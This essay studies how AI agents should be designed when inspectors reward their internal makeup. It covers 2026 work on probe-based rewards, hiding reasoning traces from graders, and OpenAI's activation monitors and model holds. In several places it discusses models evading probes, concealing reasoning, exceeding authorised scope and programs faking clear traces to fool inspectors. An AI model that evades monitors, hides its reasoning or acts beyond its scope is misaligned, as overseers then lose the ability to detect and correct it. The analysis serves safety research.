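In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used internal features as the reward for training Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to correct its own false claims. Checking claims is expensive, so they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check only a sample with web search. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts.

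When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and the reward also depended on whether the text was clear and relevant. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Having Gemini check everything would have cost an estimated $344,064.

With the complete system, which also generated 32 candidate corrections and picked the best, Gemma made 58% fewer false claims. Ten of those percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from corrections that dealt with a false claim. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing, which improved the rest of the answer. The untrained model made about 31% fewer false claims when it used the same monitoring and inserted its corrections while writing, so roughly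 half of the improvement didn't require training on the probes.

This reward depends on the text the model writes, not on the model's makeup. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a *frozen* copy of the original Gemma while it processes text written by the model in training. If two models write the same correction, the frozen copy has the same activations and both models get the same reward. The probes are in effect a grader of outputs that takes little compute, so the reward passes the formal test. The reward would fail the test if the probes read the activations of the model in training.

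Prasad and colleagues froze the copy because many researchers worry that a model trained against a probe will learn to evade it. When they ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations, the probes picked out good corrections about as well as before. They conclude that learning the behaviour was easier for Gemma than evading the probes, but warn that this could change with more training.

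### Hiding reasoning traces from graders

OpenAI has taken a more cautious approach to reasoning traces. In September 2026, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which includes early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its trace can teach it to conceal its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour.

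If graders see only the outputs, the reward depends only on the outputs, so it passes the formal test even if the reasoning trace is part of the model's makeup. Training can still change the trace, because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, but no grader directly rewards particular thoughts.

OpenAI still lets its monitors read information that its graders may not read. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes classifiers that examine a model's activations at every token it produces during training with tools. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. If a critical security boundary has likely been violated, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates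 that this monitoring adds 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

The classifiers are monitors rather than part of the reward, but they can affect which models OpenAI ends up with. Suppose two models behave identically and a classifier flags only one. Staff may pause that model's training while the other continues. If they then change the training and start again, they have selected against whatever the classifier detected. This influence is much weaker than a reward's, because each decision to continue or stop conveys at most one bit. It becomes stronger if developers restart often and keep only the runs that the classifiers don't flag.

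### What decisions to hold back models depended on

The main decisions OpenAI announced in 2026 seem to have depended mostly on what its models did or could do. Help Net Security links August's two-week training pause to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and to preliminary evidence that the new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Those tests measured this alignment failure through the model's behaviour.

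OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. OpenAI says it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

Before deployment, OpenAI also looks beyond a model's actions in one respect, by assessing how *monitorable* the model is, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. In the post's example, a model that writes in its trace that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out. Two models that cheat equally often can therefore get different assessments. If the trace is part of a model's makeup, a release decision that gives monitorability any weight fails the formal test, though OpenAI has a good reason to prefer the more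 monitorable model.

Inspections of activations may also start to matter more. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One is Goodfire, the company where Prasad and colleagues work, which will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether training has given models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Even with limited access, Goodfire could find a problem inside a model that has passed every behavioural test, and OpenAI would then have to decide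 whether that problem alone was reason to hold the model back.

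## Whether AI decision procedures should be judged only on fair problems

If OpenAI held back a model solely because of something Goodfire found in its activations, the model's release would depend on its makeup and not on anything it had done. Yudkowsky and Soares leave payoffs like this out when they compare decision theories. One can argue that people who build AI agents should include them:

1. Philosophers set aside makeup-dependent payoffs, which can differ between agents with the same policy, partly because the examples seemed contrived.
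2. AI agents meet such payoffs regularly.
3. Developers should judge a decision procedure for an AI agent on the problems that the agent will meet.
4. So developers should not judge it on fair problems alone.

### Any theory can lose an unfair problem

The examples in the literature are contrived, but philosophers had a better reason for excluding them. Anyone can invent a punishment for the followers of any theory, so being punished this way doesn't show that a theory is bad. This would be true even if such punishments were common.

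Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares these problems to a sabotaged drug trial. If somebody poisons everyone who receives a flu treatment and nobody else, the patients on the placebo will do better, but this is not evidence that the treatment doesn't work. Greene calls a problem *theory-intensional* if its rewards essentially refer to the theory the agent uses, and ignores such problems when measuring how well a theory works.

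The first premise is therefore true but doesn't help the argument much. If the poisoner moved on to every hospital in the country, the treatment would still work against flu.

However, a doctor who knew about the poisoner shouldn't prescribe the treatment. Any theory can be punished by name, so we shouldn't use such punishment to judge how well a theory makes decisions, but that doesn't justify installing the theory in an agent that somebody is going to punish for it.

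### How often inspectors reward makeup

At least a few real tests are unfair, though one participant in an online discussion of these problems, who conceded that such tests could matter, wasn't sure there were any. Programmers have entered tournaments with programs that searched their opponents' code for particular words, and OpenAI considers how monitorable a model is before deploying it. An inspector who matches hashes or relies on a probe can also treat two programs differently even when they act alike.

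These inspectors examine a program's file, code, reasoning trace or activations, not whether it follows causal, evidential or functional decision theory. Their payoffs favour a theory only if programs that follow it are more likely to have the feature they reward. Suppose an auditor approves only programs whose behaviour she can prove, and approval is worth 10 points. She can do this for 80% of programs that apply a fixed rule, but for only 40% of programs that simulate other agents before acting. Fixed-rule programs then average 8 points and simulating programs average 4, even though the auditor doesn't consider which decision theory they follow.

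The second premise is easy to defend if tiny differences count, because few real inspectors pass the strict test of fairness. But a developer can ignore a difference of a dollar, so the argument works only if large differences are common. There is much less evidence for that.

The frequency will also depend on what an agent does. In the 2026 interview, Oesterheld tells Filan that a charity could publish the code of the AI system that manages its donations. A trading firm usually hides its code because competitors could use it to profit at the firm's expense. The charity's system will therefore probably deal with more parties that have read its code, although people can still judge the trading system by the firm's name.

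### Rational choices and profitable dispositions

A participant in another online discussion questioned whether it is useful to define fair problems at all, and proposed looking for the decision theory that offers the best trade-off over the distribution of problems that people or their AIs will actually face. Greene accepts a similar method for agents with limited time and computing power, in which researchers choose a set of problems and compare each theory's weighted average success. But Greene thinks nearly all research of this kind should still exclude theory-intensional problems.

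Schwarz's more basic objection, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is that an agent's choices aren't rational just because an engineer would be wise to build agents that make them. If somebody punishes agents that follow functional decision theory by giving them only bad options, he says, an engineer would be wise not to build one, but that doesn't settle what it is rational for an agent to choose. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. You would probably never have received the threat if you were the kind of person who refuses, but he considers this irrelevant once you have received it.

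In a comment below the review, he suggests testing theories across a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". This test can reverse an engineer's ranking. Consider Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and two agents who each do the same thing whatever they see:

| | If the million is there | If it isn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
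| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Schwarz compares the agents in the same situation, so the two-boxer is $1,000 ahead in both of the first two columns. An engineer who wants a rich agent looks at the last column, which also accounts for how often each agent finds the million.

His test hardly needs to be restricted to fair problems. If a mind reader gives functional agents bad options, the test compares them only with other agents who have the same bad options, so the mind reader's hostility doesn't count against them. The restriction is still necessary when the agent's makeup affects the payoff *after* the agent has chosen, as with the offer of $10 for choosing X because it comes first in the alphabet.

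*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* similarly argues that a standard for rational choices may be a poor procedure for making them. Checkmate determines who wins at chess, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. The essay adds that the best procedure depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that it would be great news to learn that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory. The essay replies that in a world where people burn the theory's followers at the stake, any parent would hope she followed something else. According to the essay, the answer to "what should we code into an AI?" will probably be messy and depend on such facts and on the agent's computing resources.

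The third premise is plausible if a developer is deciding what to build. But it doesn't follow that the program she should build will always choose rationally.

### A designer can choose the makeup

Suppose a mind reader will give $1,000,000 to any program that doesn't follow causal decision theory. A causal program that is already running can't do anything to get the money, but its designer could have gotten it by installing a different procedure. Even a designer who follows causal decision theory herself should install something else, because doing so causes the payment.

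The designer's problem is fair even when the agent's is not. The designer's action is to submit a program, and any two designers who submit the same program get the same payoff, however they chose it.

A commenter on Schwarz's review argues that punishing agents for following functional decision theory can't count against the theory. An agent can use the theory to change its decisions, but not to change which theory it started with, and every other theory has the same limitation. This argument is a good defence of an agent that is already running, but a designer who could have installed another theory can't use it.

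Greene says that when the prediction takes place before the agent is born, we may be measuring how well an "agent generator" works rather than how rationally the resulting agents decide. A developer who writes and releases programs is an agent generator in this sense.

Designers and agents can disagree about fair problems too. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent, and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right box. She left a note saying that she had predicted the agent would take the right box. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion.

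Functional decision theory recommends the left box, which the essay considers absurd because the agent can see the bomb. A designer has a different calculation to make before the prediction. If the simulated agent also sees a bomb:

- A program that takes the right box pays $100.
- A program that takes the left box pays nothing, except that once in 10²⁴ cases it burns.

The designer should prefer the program that takes the left box unless its survival is worth more than $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the essay, replies that nobody should state a decision problem without specifying how agents get into it. By his standard, we should judge a program on all the cases that could have arisen from the start, including the overwhelmingly likely ones where a program that takes the left box finds no bomb. This is a sensible standard for a developer, but it doesn't refute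 the essay's claim that the one unlucky agent should save itself.

The essay suggests evaluating agents and actions separately by their expected utility. Defecting in a single Prisoner's Dilemma could then be the right action even if the right sort of agent to be is one who cooperates, for example because others can tell what sort of agent it is. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a forum post from July 2026, similarly removes part of the dispute from decision theory by treating the reason for following through on a commitment as something like cooperation with one's past self.

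A designer can also change what an agent wants. Schwarz says that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal agent that cares about others. Suppose two identical prisoners each serve 1 year if both stay silent and 5 if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10. For a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, staying silent never increases their combined time, and it reduces that time from 10 years to 2 if her twin also stays silent.

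Schwarz also suggests giving an agent enough pride to refuse blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares' version, where paying costs $1,000 and publication costs $1,000,000, a causal agent refuses, as a functional agent does, if it values defying the blackmailer at more than $999,000. If an inspector rejects functional agents by name, a developer can get the same refusals from the proud causal agent. But its pride could make it dangerous in other situations, and the caring causal agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz thinks this kind of problem practically never arises. His claim is less convincing for programs, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it in advance.

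### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit its own code can change how it makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares write that functional decision theory is, as far as they know, "reflectively stable in fair problems", meaning that an agent using it wouldn't want to switch to another theory in those problems. Even if the agent received a blackmail letter by mistake, it wouldn't switch to causal decision theory and pay, because agents who do that attract more blackmail.

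This stability doesn't extend to unfair problems. If a mind reader will scan an agent tomorrow and give it $1,000,000 unless it follows functional decision theory, an agent that follows that theory should rewrite itself tonight. This holds as long as the agent would lose less than $1,000,000 in later problems by switching theories. A causal agent should do the same if the mind reader withholds the money from causal agents instead. The problem still fails the formal test of fairness, because two programs that never rewrite themselves can have the same policy and get different payoffs. But an agent that could have rewritten itself in time but didn't loses the money through its own choice.

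The best program for an agent can depend on when the reader gets its code. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider an agent whose code we can change after somebody has copied it but before it acts. They say causal decision theory correctly advises reprogramming the agent to defect, because changing it no longer changes the copy. If we could write the code before it was copied, we should make both programs cooperate.

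A causal agent that rewrites itself at noon has the same reason to distinguish between early and late readers. Its new code can influence a predictor who scans it in the afternoon, so the code should take one box when facing her. The new code can't influence a predictor who already made her decision from a morning scan, so it should still take both of her boxes, and the agent gets only $1,000 if she foresaw this. Rewriting itself therefore helps a causal agent only with later readers. A functional agent would take one box in both cases, as long as the predictor modelled its decision.

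### Comparing two designs

A developer can take both kinds of problem into account by estimating how often each occurs. Suppose design A earns 10 points on average in fair problems and 2 in problems with makeup-dependent payoffs, while design B earns 9 and 8. If *m* is the share of problems with makeup-dependent payoffs, their averages are:

- Design A: 10(1 − *m*) + 2*m* = 10 − 8*m*
- Design B: 9(1 − *m*) + 8*m* = 9 − *m*

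B is better if 9 − *m* is greater than 10 − 8*m*, which means that *m* is greater than 1/7, or about 14.3%.

| Share of makeup-dependent problems | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| 20% | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 6 | 8.5 |

A is only 1 point ahead of B on fair problems but 6 points behind on unfair ones, so a fairly small share of unfair problems is enough to make B better overall.

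If the developer doesn't know *m* and wants the highest expected score, she only needs its expected value. If she thinks 5% and 30% are equally likely, that value is 17.5%, so A's expected score is 8.6 and B's is about 8.8. She should choose B, even though A would score higher if *m* were 5%.

She should also check how much of the difference comes from the decision procedure. If auditors mostly reject A because its code is badly organised, she could tidy the code without changing how A decides. If this raised A's score in makeup-dependent problems from 2 to 6, A's average would be 10 − 4*m*, and B would be better only when *m* is above one third.

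She might instead combine the designs in a program that identifies the kind of problem it faces and then acts like the design that does better there. This is a good idea when the problems reward different behaviour. But when payoffs depend on a program's makeup, an inspector may examine the combined program before it can switch. If the inspector rejects anything that contains A's code, the combined program scores 2 in that inspector's problems, just as A does.

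The calculation ranks the designs for one environment. Design A may have made the best available choice in every problem and still scored 2 where inspectors disliked its code. If the inspectors had the opposite preference, A would score 8 and B would score 2. A would then be better at every value of *m*, even though both designs would make the same decisions as before. A developer can use the ranking to decide what to release, but not to show that B follows the better theory of rational choice.

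### When inspectors change their methods

The scores and shares may not last, because inspectors and other developers respond to what people build. Suppose inspectors favour B because it writes clear reasoning traces. At first, 90% of well-behaved programs and 30% of badly behaved ones write clear traces. If the two groups are equally large, a program with clear traces has a 75% chance of being well behaved:

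0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

Developers of badly behaved programs then have a reason to train them to write clear traces too. Once 90% of those programs do so, the chance falls to 50% and the traces give the inspectors no information. If the inspectors stop rewarding clear traces and B's score on makeup-dependent problems drops from 8 to 3, B is better than A only when *m* is above one half.

Other programs can also adapt to a design's decisions. Suppose a program playing the game of Chicken swerves whenever it reads that its opponent never will. It does well as long as such opponents are rare. If the design becomes popular, other developers have a reason to submit programs that never swerve, and to make this as obvious as possible. The design may then do worse in fair problems too.

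The value of *m* can also depend on the developer's choice. Inspectors have more reason to develop a special test for a common design than for a rare one. Suppose 25% of the problems that the more common design meets have makeup-dependent payoffs, compared with 5% for the rarer one. With the original scores, the averages are:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| A is more common | 8 | 8.95 |
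| B is more common | 9.6 | 8.75 |

The rarer design does better in both rows. If developers choose whichever design is currently ahead, they will move from A to B until inspectors turn their attention to B, and then have a reason to move back. If a developer's release will make a design common, she should therefore compare designs using the figures she expects after inspectors have responded.

Recording scores on fair and unfair problems separately also helps when an auditor changes her test. If the fair problems stay the same, the developer can keep the scores on those, 10 and 9, and remeasure only the scores on the unfair ones, 2 and 8. A developer who has recorded only B's average of 8.8 can't work out how the new test changes it.
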